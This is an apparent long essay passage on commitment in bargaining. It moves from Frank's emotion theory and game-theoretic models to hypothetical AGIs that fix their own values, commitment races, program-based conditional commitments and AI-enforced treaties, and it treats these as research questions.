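Frank also predicts a lasting mixture of honest people and cheats, but he attributes it to the cost of checking someone's character. Suppose a cook can spend $2,000 to find out for certain whether a bookkeeper is honest. Checking saves her $10,000 if he is a cheat, so it is worth doing only if more than one bookkeeper in five is a cheat. If fewer are, cooks stop checking and the number of cheats rises. If checking cost $4,000, two in five would be cheats. Frank's general claim in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*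 is that the more it costs to detect character, the more cheats there will be.

Hirshleifer came to a similar conclusion about passions. He looked at a rule of behaviour he calls the Silver Rule, which is related to Tit for Tat, the strategy of repaying each act in kind. People who follow the Silver Rule lose out to selfish, rational players unless they have a high enough chance of recognising such players.

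### Does the theory need people to act against their own preferences?

In *Emotions as Strategic Signals* (2004), the philosophers Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel argue that Frank's game theory is mistaken because it relies on constrained maximisation, which they say makes no sense. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed the idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

Gauthier was thinking of the prisoner's dilemma, and the restaurant becomes one if both partners can cheat. Suppose each gets 20 if both are honest and 10 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 35 and his partner gets 0. Whatever the other does, each does better by cheating, so if both do what is best for themselves, they will both cheat and get 10 each rather than 20.

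Gauthier calls such people straightforward maximisers. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone he expects to do the same, and cheats everyone else. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other will get 20 each. MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier argues it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the highest utility anyone can attain in practice, and that it is rational to act on the disposition once a person has it.

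Some objections to this argument concern how well people can recognise each other. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, points out that a constrained maximiser will sometimes trust a cheat, so having *some* chance of cooperating isn't enough. By Heath's formula, with the numbers above, he would have to recognise straightforward maximisers more than half the time. Everyone would also have to know how good everyone else was at recognising them. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case holds only for one person who joins a population following simple rules, not for a population in which everyone is choosing a strategy.

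Ross and Dumouchel rely on a more basic objection by the game theorist Ken Binmore. In game theory, the payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about. If a player would get more of what he wants by cheating, whatever the other player does, then he is not choosing what he wants most when he stays honest. If he prefers to be honest, then the stated payoffs are wrong and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. So no rational player cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

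The best defence of Frank is that his theory doesn't need constrained maximisation. In the 1987 article, people choose a *utility function*, and a person with a conscience who stays honest is doing what he most wants to do. The table shows one partner's payoffs in the restaurant, first in money alone and then including the guilt from cheating an honest partner.

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
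|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 20 | 0 |
| Cheat, counting only money | 35 | 10 |
| Cheat, counting guilt as well | 15 | 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma if we count only money, but counting guilt as well makes it an assurance game, in which each partner wants to be honest if the other is honest and to cheat if the other cheats. Two partners who both have a conscience can therefore cooperate without either acting against his own preferences. This is an example of the preference-choice model, with a conscience in place of a horror of accepting less than $80.

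Ross and Dumouchel end up quite close to this view. They think Frank has identified something real, and that emotions can serve as commitments in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether to classify the game by its monetary payoffs or by what the players want. They differ more over what emotions are. Ross and Dumouchel see an emotion as a social signal that gets its meaning from culture and helps people agree on which game they are playing, rather than as a state inside a person. They also base their reading of Frank partly on later revisions to his theory, which a defence of the 1987 article may not cover.

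Binmore also questions whether people can see each other's dispositions at all, and the reply does not address this. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) accuses both Frank and Gauthier of what game theorists call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, and says that newspapers contain countless stories of successful deceit. Even in the assurance game, a partner with a conscience will cheat if he expects the other to, so his conscience helps him only if the other partner can recognise it.

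### Promises between minds that can edit themselves

An agent that can rewrite its own values could give itself a conscience instead of relying on evolution to provide one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions this possibility in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), though the paper otherwise argues, as Omohundro did, that intelligent agents will guard their values, which he calls final goals. Bostrom says that an agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners cannot trust it to do its part. It might therefore make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Agents that could change their goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals with each other.

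The goal of keeping one's promises is attractive because it works for almost any deal. The agent doesn't have to learn to love restaurants or hate cheating cooks, because it can promise whatever the deal requires and will then want to do it. Once it has made a promise it wants to keep, it also has some reason to preserve this goal, since without it the agent might break the promise.

But the goal would apply to bad promises as well as good ones. Today, a robber gains nothing by making his victim promise to send him money next week, because she won't send it. If she can't bear to break a promise, he has a reason to threaten her until she makes one. If threats also count as commitments, the goal would make an agent carry them out even when dropping them would be better for everyone. To avoid these problems, an agent would have to decide in advance which promises count.

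Miller and his co-authors, who proposed the $100 example, point out that the ability to edit oneself can make promises *less* believable at first. People often keep their word to protect their reputation. An AGI has less to lose by breaking a promise, because it could change its values afterwards so that new partners would trust it. Other agents know this, so they give less weight to its reputation and may expect it to change its values before they will deal with it. Miller and his co-authors compare this to a spell that forces a person to tell the truth. If everyone could cast it on themselves before a first date or a business negotiation, anyone who didn't would look dishonest.

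They also warn against becoming unable to lie. In their example, an AGI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AGI knows which. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If he can't tell which it is, he will raid only the fields around it. Suppose the AGI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 10 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows the AGI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says, and it loses 10 each time. If everyone knows it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true. The attacker can then infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the AGI loses 50 on average. Keeping promises and always telling the truth are different values, and an agent might do well to adopt only the first.

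### Alliances made by blending goals

Two agents can also form an alliance by each adopting part of the other's goals. The paperclip agent and the thumbtack agent did this before they met the powerful stranger that hated paperclips.

To see why they might do it, suppose each has enough steel to make 100 items. Neither trusts the other, so each uses 40 per cent of its steel on defences, and they make 60 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks. If both disarmed, they could make 100 of each. But a promise to disarm is not credible, because an agent that kept its weapons could seize all the steel and make 200 of its favourite item.

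Now suppose both agents change their values so that a paperclip and a thumbtack are each worth half a point. Making 100 of each is worth 100 points. Seizing the steel to make 200 paperclips is also worth 100 points, minus whatever is lost in the fight, so neither agent has a reason to attack. They can both disarm, and each is better off by its original values, with 100 of its favourite item instead of 60.

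Miller and his co-authors call this a kind of conservation of preferences. The paperclip agent gives up half of its concern for paperclips only because the thumbtack agent takes on an equal amount of concern for them.

Under the simple version of the new values, however, 200 thumbtacks are as good as 100 thumbtacks and 100 paperclips. If a thumbtack takes slightly less steel than a paperclip, both agents will want to make only thumbtacks, and the paperclip agent will have lost everything it originally cared about without anyone threatening it. It could avoid this by insisting on a different blend, in which each extra item of a kind adds less value than the one before. For example, if the agents add the square root of the number of paperclips to the square root of the number of thumbtacks, 100 of each scores 20, while 200 of one kind scores only about 14.

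Blending goals has one advantage over a promise to divide the steel. A promise covers only what the two agents thought of when they made it, and each might look for loopholes afterwards. If they want the same things, neither has any interest in finding a loophole. (A treaty that an AI system enforces could also deal with some unforeseen cases, and it would leave both agents' values alone.)

### How emotions differ from fixed values

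The theory of emotions supports only part of the case for fixed values, because neither Hirshleifer's parent nor Frank's bookkeeper needs values that can never change. The parent's gratitude only has to last until he gives the child the money. Emotions also have features that fixed values would lack.

A commitment that rests on a person's own values can fade. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, distinguish subjective commitment, in which a person sticks to a course of action because he values it for itself, from objective commitment, in which he has arranged to suffer some outside penalty if he changes course. They imagine a suicide bomber who wants revenge but may still falter at the last moment. A bomber who has recorded a video about his plan is more reliable, because he and his family would become outcasts if he backed out. The paper also describes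 an alcoholic whose employer has demoted him for drinking at work. He expects his shame to wear off, so he sticks the demotion letter on his drinks cabinet.

A fixed value would be a subjective commitment that does not wear off. Fessler and Quintelier accept that someone whose preferences never change needs no outside penalty to make him follow through. This would make a fixed value better than an emotion for promises that take decades to carry out. It would be worse after a threat has failed, because a parent with a fixed desire for revenge would not calm down as an angry parent does.

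Emotions also depend on the situation. People are usually less angry about an accident than about an insult, and an apology can make them less angry still. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) tests a model in which anger depends on what people believe, so merely announcing a threat can help make it credible. Someone who designed a fixed value would have to work out in advance how it should apply to accidents, apologies and misunderstandings, and could not correct it later.

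People can also fake emotions. Frank answers that we rely on emotional signs because they are hard to fake, and would stop if they were easy to fake. Collins is not convinced, because many psychopaths seem trustworthy. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe an experiment in which an actress with an outrageous demand got better offers when she made an angry face. Evolution may have improved both these tricks and people's ability to detect them. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes this as a possible arms race that either side could win.

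Making a value permanent doesn't make it visible. A blush is a useful signal because people can't control it, but a mind that can edit its own values can probably also edit the outward signs of those values. Its partners would have to inspect its values directly, and the inspection would have to be good at catching cheats as well as recognising honest agents. If an inspection passed 99 per cent of agents with a fixed conscience but also 40 per cent of cheats, the honest agents in the restaurant example would earn $19,900 on average and the cheats $20,000.

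## The view that rivals who all fix their values end up worse off

In the $100 example, only one agent made itself hate agreeing to less than $80, but its rival could have done the same. Suppose each agent chooses between staying flexible and fixing a demand for $80, and neither sees the other's choice until it has made its own. Two flexible agents split the money evenly. A fixed agent gets $80 against a flexible one. Two fixed agents get nothing, because $100 can't cover both demands. The table shows these material payoffs, with the first agent's payoff first.

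| | Rival stays flexible | Rival fixes a demand for $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Fix a demand for $80 | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. An agent does better by fixing its values if its rival stays flexible ($80 rather than $50), but by staying flexible if its rival fixes its values ($20 rather than nothing). So there are two equilibria, each with one agent fixing its values and the other staying flexible. Each agent would prefer to be the one that fixes, since it would get $60 more, but the game doesn't determine which one will.

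There is also an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random. Let *x* be the probability that the rival fixes its values. An agent that fixes its own values expects 80(1 − *x*), and an agent that stays flexible expects 20*x* + 50(1 − *x*). These are equal when *x* is 0.6. If both agents fix their values with probability 0.6, neither can gain by changing its strategy, and each expects $32. They both fix their values, and so get nothing, 36 per cent of the time. Each would be $18 better off if neither could change its values, but neither can bring that about alone.

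The loss grows with the amount a fixed agent demands. For a demand of *d* dollars, where *d* is between 50 and 100, each agent fixes its values with probability (*d* − 50)/50 and expects *d*(100 − *d*)/50 dollars. If the demand is $60, bargaining fails 4 per cent of the time and each agent expects $48. If it is $99, bargaining fails 96 per cent of the time and each expects less than $2.

In the two uneven equilibria, the agents split the full $100. If each were equally likely to fix its values first, and the other always found out in time to stay flexible, each would get $80 half the time and $20 the other half. That averages $50, the same as if neither could fix its values. Rivals as a group are worse off only if both sometimes fix their values, each before learning that the other has done so. They then cannot agree on a split, since each would still rather leave the $100 than accept $50.

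### Commitments that sometimes fail

The economist Vincent Crawford was the first to turn Schelling's account of commitment into a formal model, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) gives a simpler version of the model. In it, two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, they have a deal. If not, each learns what backing down would cost him and then decides whether to do it. With probability *q* the cost is greater than the sum at stake, so he has to stick to his demand. Otherwise backing down costs him nothing.

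Suppose *q* is 20 per cent and the rival demands $50. A bargainer who also demands $50 is sure to get it. If he demands the full $100 instead, 80 per cent of the time he can back down and take the $50. In another 16 per cent of cases he is stuck with his demand and his rival is not, so he gets $100. Both are stuck in the remaining 4 per cent. On average he gets at least $56, so an even split is not stable. By the same calculation, demanding $100 yields more on average whenever *q* is below one half, and Dutta proves that for any such *q* every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. When *q* is higher, an even split can be stable, but for any *q* below 100 per cent there is also an equilibrium in which the bargainers fail to agree with probability *q*².

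Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, went further and found conditions under which conflict is the only predicted outcome. In their model, attempting to commit slightly lowers a bargainer's payoff. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, however large the demand, and a bargainer whose attempt fails is flexible. They remove any option that does worse than some alternative whatever the rival does, and repeat with the remaining options.

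Demands for half or less can be ruled out first. A flexible bargainer already gets half from a flexible rival, so there is no point in paying to insist on it. A demand for $80 can be ruled out next. A bargainer could instead try to commit to claiming the whole $100 eight times in ten and stay flexible the other two. If the attempts succeed and the rival is flexible, this brings $90 on average instead of $80. If the rival has committed to more than half, the $80 demand would bring nothing, so the bargainer loses nothing by giving it up.

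That leaves two options, staying flexible and trying to take everything. Suppose the rival tries to take everything. If the rival succeeds, a flexible bargainer gets nothing, so he may as well have tried too. If the rival fails, the bargainer could win the full $100 by trying. Trying is therefore better if it costs little enough, and it is also better against a flexible rival. Both bargainers try, and they end up in conflict when both succeed. If the two attempts are independent, that happens with probability *q*². The table shows the results for a division of $100, leaving out the small cost of trying.

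| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of conflict | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | $49.50 |
| 50% | 25% | $37.50 |
| 90% | 81% | $9.50 |
| 99% | 98% | $1.00 |

More reliable ways to commit make both sides poorer, at least until they become perfect. If attempts never fail, a bargainer who knows that his rival is claiming everything has no reason to pay for an attempt of his own. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes in that case. In two of them one side takes everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. At the other extreme, Tatur proves in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as commitments become very unreliable, the outcome approaches a version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. For two equally placed people dividing $100, it is an even split.

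An agent that could really fix its values would be near the bottom of the table, and its failed attempts might also be worse than the model assumes. In the model, a bargainer whose attempt fails is still free to compromise. But an agent that fixed its values without convincing its rival could not give way if the rival held out for half.

Topi Miettinen describes a related model in his chapter of *Bargaining* (Karagözoğlu and Hyndman, 2022). In this model, commitments wear off at random, and the bargainers can then try again. They lose time instead of the whole sum, and they share the money more evenly. Miettinen thinks the model fits some real disputes. American strikes, for example, have been about equally likely to end in any given week no matter how long they had lasted, as the model implies. Models in which each side hides information predict that a strike becomes more likely to end as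 it goes on, and health insurance claims in Britain do follow that pattern. Fixed values never wear off, so two agents whose values were incompatible would not get another try.

### Whether foresight leads to smaller demands

An agent clever enough to rewrite its values could presumably foresee all this and ask for less. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, models bargainers who take the danger into account when choosing how tough to be. Being tougher brings a larger share if the talks succeed but makes them more likely to break down. Whoever has the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, and so less reason to become tougher. In equilibrium, both are equally tough and split the money evenly.

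Rivals who foresee the risk of breakdown do restrain themselves, but possibly not by much. In Rasmusen's first example, the talks break down half the time, so two people dividing $100 would expect $25 each. Each weighs only his own loss from a breakdown. They restrain themselves more if the risk of breakdown rises more steeply as they get tougher. In other versions of the example, the risk falls to a third or a sixth, and it can come as close to zero as one likes.

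Dutta gives another reason for restraint. Suppose the loss from backing down can be small, large or anything in between, and both sides learn the losses almost exactly before deciding whether to give way. He illustrates this with a dispute in India between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. Both sides made demands before they knew how the public would react. Once huge crowds came out for Hazare, everyone could see that the government would lose less by backing down, and it did. In such a dispute, a side that demands more leaves its opponent less to gain by conceding, so the opponent is more likely to hold firm. Dutta shows that neither side then demands everything. If both sides face the same loss, disagreement disappears. If their losses are independent, it disappears when large losses are common enough.

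In a later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. But both of these results are about people who can back down if they accept a penalty, as a politician can break a public pledge and risk losing the next election. Someone with fixed values can't give way during bargaining as Dutta's bargainers do, so any restraint has to come before the values are fixed.

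The order of events can give a bargainer a reason to demand less than everything. Miettinen reports work by Li and by Chung and Wood on cases where the second bargainer sees the first's attempt to commit himself before deciding whether to make his own. The first then has a reason to leave the second enough that he would rather not risk a conflict. For example, if attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and the two are dividing $100, the first has to leave the second about $33. This depends on the second seeing exactly how much the first demands. If he sees it only roughly, both may go back to demanding everything.

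Future bargains can also restrain people. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies two players who divide a new sum in every period. When neither has committed, they divide it the way they divided the last one. If they met only once, they would never commit to anything less than the whole sum. But when each division sets a precedent, and the players are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. Each would like to avoid that small loss, but commits because staying flexible would give the other a chance to take everything and make that the new precedent.

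This is the best evidence that commitment need not end in conflict. Pei doesn't show that players will reach these equilibria, though. His players also choose again in each period, whereas an agent that permanently fixes its values chooses only once, often before it knows whom it will meet.

An agent might do well to fix a demand for half. Two agents with this rule would always agree on how to divide $100. Ellingsen (1995), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, finds that evolution favours the rule when everyone knows how much there is to divide. People who follow it accept half or more and refuse anything less, so someone who demands $80 gets nothing from them. When the amount is uncertain, a rigid rule will sometimes prevent a good deal, and more flexible people can survive. But greedy people then appear as well, because they can exploit the flexible ones, and some bargains fail.

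Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, find a similar trade-off in a model of international conflict. In their model, actors' feelings about fighting can differ from its effect on their resources, and actors who end up with more resources reproduce more. "Irrationally" tough actors get better terms when they reach a deal, but they also get into more wasteful conflicts. Selection does not remove this toughness, and the biases that evolve inevitably lead to some conflict. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) reaches a compatible conclusion about small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries. The preferences that survive in these groups lead players to reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept on ordinary calculation, and to fight instead.

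These findings are about selection, and an agent that chose its own values might choose better. But even with foresight, it would have a reason to be tough. In these models, selection already works against agents that lose too much by fighting, yet some conflict remains because being a little tougher than one's neighbours is still an advantage.

### The race to commit first

If going first is worth $60, both agents have a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this rush could lead AGIs into disaster. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their situation came about. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they usually give in to credible threats themselves. Among these agents, whoever commits first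 can largely control what the others do.

Committing "first" here means committing before learning of a rival's commitment, even if the rival made it earlier. An agent that knows of its rival's commitment will adapt to it, but one that doesn't yet know can still commit, and the rival may then be the one that adapts. So knowing about one's rivals can be a handicap, and each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought much about them. They would all do better if everyone waited and learned more, but each can gain by committing a little sooner than the rest.

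Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that see part of this danger. Each thinks about game theory for a while and then modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily, but they have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

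The two rules often agree, and both would divide $100 evenly between two people who simply want money. But suppose the first agent has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution still gives it $50, because 50 × 50 is larger than, say, 40 × 60. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the most the first agent can hope for is $50 and the most its rival can hope for is $100, so each gets two thirds of its maximum, or about $33 and $67. Now suppose the first agent has fixed the Nash rule and its rival the other one. The first insists on $50 and the rival insists on $67, and each thinks the other is bullying it. (If they had fixed the rules the other way round, they would ask for $33 and $50 and have money left over.)

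People have had milder versions of this dispute in laboratory experiments. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes experiments by Alvin Roth and his collaborators in which pairs of people bargained over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, which was typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. The players could send each other messages, and neither got anything if they failed to agree by a deadline. They could divide the tickets equally, or give 80 to the player with the smaller prize and 20 to the other, which gave each an expected $4. Depending on the conditions, 8 to 33 per cent of pairs failed to agree. Failures were most common when both players knew enough to propose more than one fair division, or when they were unsure what the other knew.

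Roth suggested that such players were in effect randomising, as the two agents do in the $100 game. If each player insists on one of these two divisions, the same method predicts that they will fail to agree 22.5 per cent of the time. A later, more comprehensive experiment cast doubt on this explanation. The failures still need explaining, though, because the players wanted to win, knew what was at stake and could change their minds until the last minute.

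Kokotajlo suggests that even a highly intelligent agent might commit itself this rashly, because the pressure to commit early may act on an AGI before it has become wise. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she could have made that threat binding. He once resolved to follow a particular decision theory from then on, and he is now glad that he could not bind himself to it.

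Kokotajlo argues that people seldom carry out ruinous threats today mostly because they lack the means to commit to them, whereas an AGI might only have to alter its code. An AGI might also care less about its reputation if it doubts that there are other powerful agents who would exploit any weakness. He is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and he presents the argument as a reason to study them before anyone builds such agents.

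### Refusing to give way

Committing first helps an agent only if the slower side gives way. Suppose a rival has fixed a demand for $80 out of $100, and the slower agent accepts the remaining $20 only 60 per cent of the time. The rival can then expect $48, which is less than the $50 it would have got by staying flexible. The slower agent can respond to any other demand for more than half by accepting it just rarely enough that the rival expects slightly less than $50. It would accept a $90 demand a little under 56 per cent of the time. No such demand then does better than staying flexible, however early the rival makes it.

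Against a rival that has already fixed a demand for $80, this policy gives the agent an expected $12, instead of the $20 it would get by always accepting. But if rivals know about the policy in advance, they have no reason to fix such demands, so the agent will rarely take this loss. The policy also makes honest disagreements about fairness less destructive. Suppose the agent thinks its fair share is $50 and meets a rival that sincerely thinks its own is $67. The agent will accept an offer of the remaining $33 nearly three quarters of the time, refusing just often enough to keep the rival's average below $50. They will fail to agree about one time in four, whereas two agents that both refused to compromise would fail every time.

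The policy is hard to keep to, though, because it is also a commitment. An agent that chooses only by expected consequences will take the $20, and Kokotajlo is not worried about agents that would refuse it. The disagreement is partly about which kind of agent people will build. Designers who follow the standard account of rational choice, in which each player makes its best response to what the other has done, may well build the kind that gives way.

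The rival may also have fixed its values without expecting anyone to refuse, perhaps because it thought most agents it met would give way, or because it committed before considering whether they would. The slower agent can still refuse and stop the rival from profiting, but then both lose. If each side has resolved to ignore the other's commitments and they have different demands in mind, bargaining will break down because neither will give way.

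DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes a more drastic way to refuse, which is to avoid finding out what the rival has done. Suppose Alice plans to use a sophisticated bargaining procedure but cannot yet commit to it. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but he would want to only if he expected it to influence her. Alice can therefore block herself from learning of his commitment until her own procedure is in place, and show him that she has done so. But Bob can do the same, and when they meet they may find that she has committed to demanding 50 per cent and he to demanding 70.

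DiGiovanni does not assume that such agents will predict each other well enough to reach an equilibrium. In the $100 game, the 36 per cent chance of failure holds only if each agent correctly judges how likely the other is to fix its values. If each were confident that the other would give way, both would fix a demand for $80, and they would fail every time. DiGiovanni hopes to limit the damage with safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave neither side worse off.

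Refusing is much easier for an agent that can deal with someone else. In *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg study groups whose members can each try to commit before every round of talks. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which commitments cause wasteful delay, and if commitments are likely enough to fail, every equilibrium has such delay. In his survey, Miettinen adds that the delay gets longer as the group grows. If a majority is enough, the group agrees immediately, because whoever proposes a deal can leave out the members with the most aggressive demands. An agent that had fixed a demand for most of the gains would then get nothing while the others shared them, but two rivals for the same territory cannot leave each other out.

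## The view that narrower commitments make fixed values unnecessary

Schelling's house buyer bound himself for a single sale without changing what he wanted. Anyone tempted to fix their values could likewise commit to one policy and stay free to change their mind about everything else. A narrow commitment can also depend on what the other side does, so two people who both commit won't necessarily deadlock, as two agents with fixed demands for $80 would. The weakness of a narrow commitment is that the person who makes it still wants the same things as before, and may later look for a way out.

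### Contracts, reputation and delegates

In the version of the restaurant example where both partners can cheat, each gets $20,000 if both are honest and $10,000 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets $35,000 and the other gets nothing. Frank's solution was a conscience, but a contract would also work. Each partner could promise to pay the other $16,000 for staying honest, with a court enforcing the promise. If both are honest, the payments cancel out and each keeps $20,000. A partner who cheats an honest one takes $35,000 but owes $16,000, which leaves him with $19,000. If the other partner cheats, honesty brings $16,000 and cheating brings $10,000. So each does better by being honest, whatever the other does, without changing his values. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study binding promises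 of payment like these, which are familiar from pay scales and bonuses.

The court has to find out who cheated, though, and Frank's bookkeeper spends $5,000 to hide that he did. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call a commitment "ex post verifiable" if observers can tell from people's actions whether they have kept it. They think almost any kind of outside enforcement requires this. A conscience doesn't require it, because it works even when nobody else would find out.

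Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that contracts also leave cases out and are expensive to enforce. Reputation can replace a court only if others can observe behaviour accurately and everyone is patient enough to care about later dealings. According to Leskelä's survey for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, reputation is least reliable when the most is at stake. An agent that expects the stakes to rise has a reason to be honest while they are low, whatever it plans to do later. If it could one day eliminate its rivals, it would have no later dealings with them to protect.

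A bargainer can also send someone else to negotiate for them. Economists call this strategic delegation and have studied it since the 1980s. In one of their examples, which Leskelä cites, a company makes its manager responsible for keeping it in the market, not for its profits. The manager will then resist threats that would persuade a profit-minded owner to leave.

Someone dividing $100 could do the same by sending an AI agent built to hate agreeing to less than $80, and could delete it after the talks. But the rival has to believe the agent has this aversion, and Leskelä notes that a delegate as complex as its owner may be just as hard to read. One remedy is to train the delegate for a single negotiation and let the rival watch the training. The owner must also be unable to replace the delegate when the rival refuses its terms. If both sides send delegates like this, neither will get anything.

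### Commitments that depend on the other side

Without a court, an unconditional commitment doesn't help the restaurant partners. Whether one partner binds herself to be honest or to cheat, the other will cheat, and if she is honest she will get nothing. She would like to commit to being honest only if he is. This is a conditional commitment, meaning that its content depends on what the other side does or has committed to. But if his commitment depends on hers in the same way, the two may be circular, with neither settling what the partners will do.

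*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a solution that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that will act for him and can read the other player's program. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The table shows what happens in the restaurant when one partner commits first and the other makes his best reply.

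| Her commitment | His best reply | She gets | He gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always be honest | Cheat | 0 | 35 |
| Always cheat | Cheat | 10 | 10 |
| Be honest only with an identical program | Submit the same program | 20 | 20 |

If he submits any other program, hers will cheat, and he will get at most 10. The result is the same if they submit their programs at the same time and each expects the other to choose this one. Gauthier's constrained maximiser also cooperates only with others like himself, but Binmore's objection to Gauthier does not apply here, because each player is choosing a program and this choice best serves that player's own preferences.

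The program avoids an endless loop because it only compares two pieces of text. This also makes it fragile, since it would cheat an equally cooperative program that had one extra space in its code. Caspar Oesterheld later designed a sturdier version. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, it cooperates straight away. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates straight away. A partner whose program always cheats would get only about 10.25 on average. The players also need proof that the code they have read is the code that will run. Some computer chips can already provide this, although Schlegel and Sun list several successful attacks on them.

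Conditional programs can also solve a problem that a change of values would not. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe a country with a strong army whose neighbour believes it is probably weak. The neighbour offers it too little territory, so they go to war. The country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two sites is vulnerable, and the neighbour could then attack that site. A program could reveal the information only to another program that had committed to a peaceful division and to not attacking the vulnerable site. If the country fixed its values instead, the neighbour would still not know how strong its army was.

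Dividing $100 is harder, because conditional programs can support almost any division, just as adopted values can. One program might accept only an even split, while another might accept only $80 for its owner. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. As in any commitment race, both may do so before either learns of the other's commitment. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that knew about the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each has a reason to leave it out.

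### Treaties enforced by AI

Programs like these work best when the possible actions are few and clear. A dispute between countries may last for decades and raise questions that nobody foresaw, so the parties may want an enforcer that can interpret their agreement. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems whose goal is a compromise between those values, and give the systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. The groups would in effect create a third party with stable values without fixing their own.

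In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how two countries might use AI to enforce a treaty. They would build an AGI that understood the treaty and had the goal of enforcing it, and store copies in several places to make it hard to destroy. All military and law-enforcement AI systems and robots in both countries would have to obey the treaty and defer to the AGI when the treaty's meaning was unclear. Each country would need to verify that the other's systems did so. MacAskill thinks this verification would be possible, at least in principle, if researchers learned to understand an AGI's neural weights. The treaty need not be permanent, and both countries might want one to avoid the losses of war.

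This would be a great deal to inspect, and a hidden force of disloyal robots might be enough to defeat the treaty. There would be far less to inspect in the two rulers' minds. But an enforcer, unlike a ruler, can be designed to be easy to inspect.

### How the devices compare

Leskelä asks whether each device can express a wide range of commitments, whether it depends on AI systems being built in a particular way, and whether its benefits outweigh its disadvantages. All the devices have serious drawbacks.

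| Device | What it can express | Main cost | Main reason to distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading each other's code | Almost any conditional commitment | Restricts how AI systems can be built | Advanced AI systems may be as hard to read as brains |
| A shared arbitrator | Almost any commitment | Huge and growing amounts of computing power | It may not understand the agents it checks |
| Networks of trust | Whatever a trusted intermediary can vouch for | Fairly low once the links exist | There may be no link where one is needed |
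| Automatic devices | Simple responses to simple triggers | Inflexibility and accidents | The owner may have arranged a way out |
| Delegates | More than an automatic device can | Training the delegate openly | The delegate may be as hard to read as its owner |
| Reputation | Promises whose results others can see | Giving up gains from cheating | It may fail when the stakes are high |

The arbitrator would be an AI system, probably with no other goals. Several parties would build it together so that none could secretly bias it. It would judge whether an agent really intended to keep a commitment, but would not punish anyone. It would need to be far more capable than the agents it judged, and even that might not be enough. Leskelä points out that people still mostly don't understand the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons, despite having billions of their own.

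Automatic devices are much easier to understand. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch nuclear missiles in response to sensor signals, with very little human involvement. But such a device cannot distinguish an attack from an event its designers failed to foresee, and unusual weather has contributed to near-launches.

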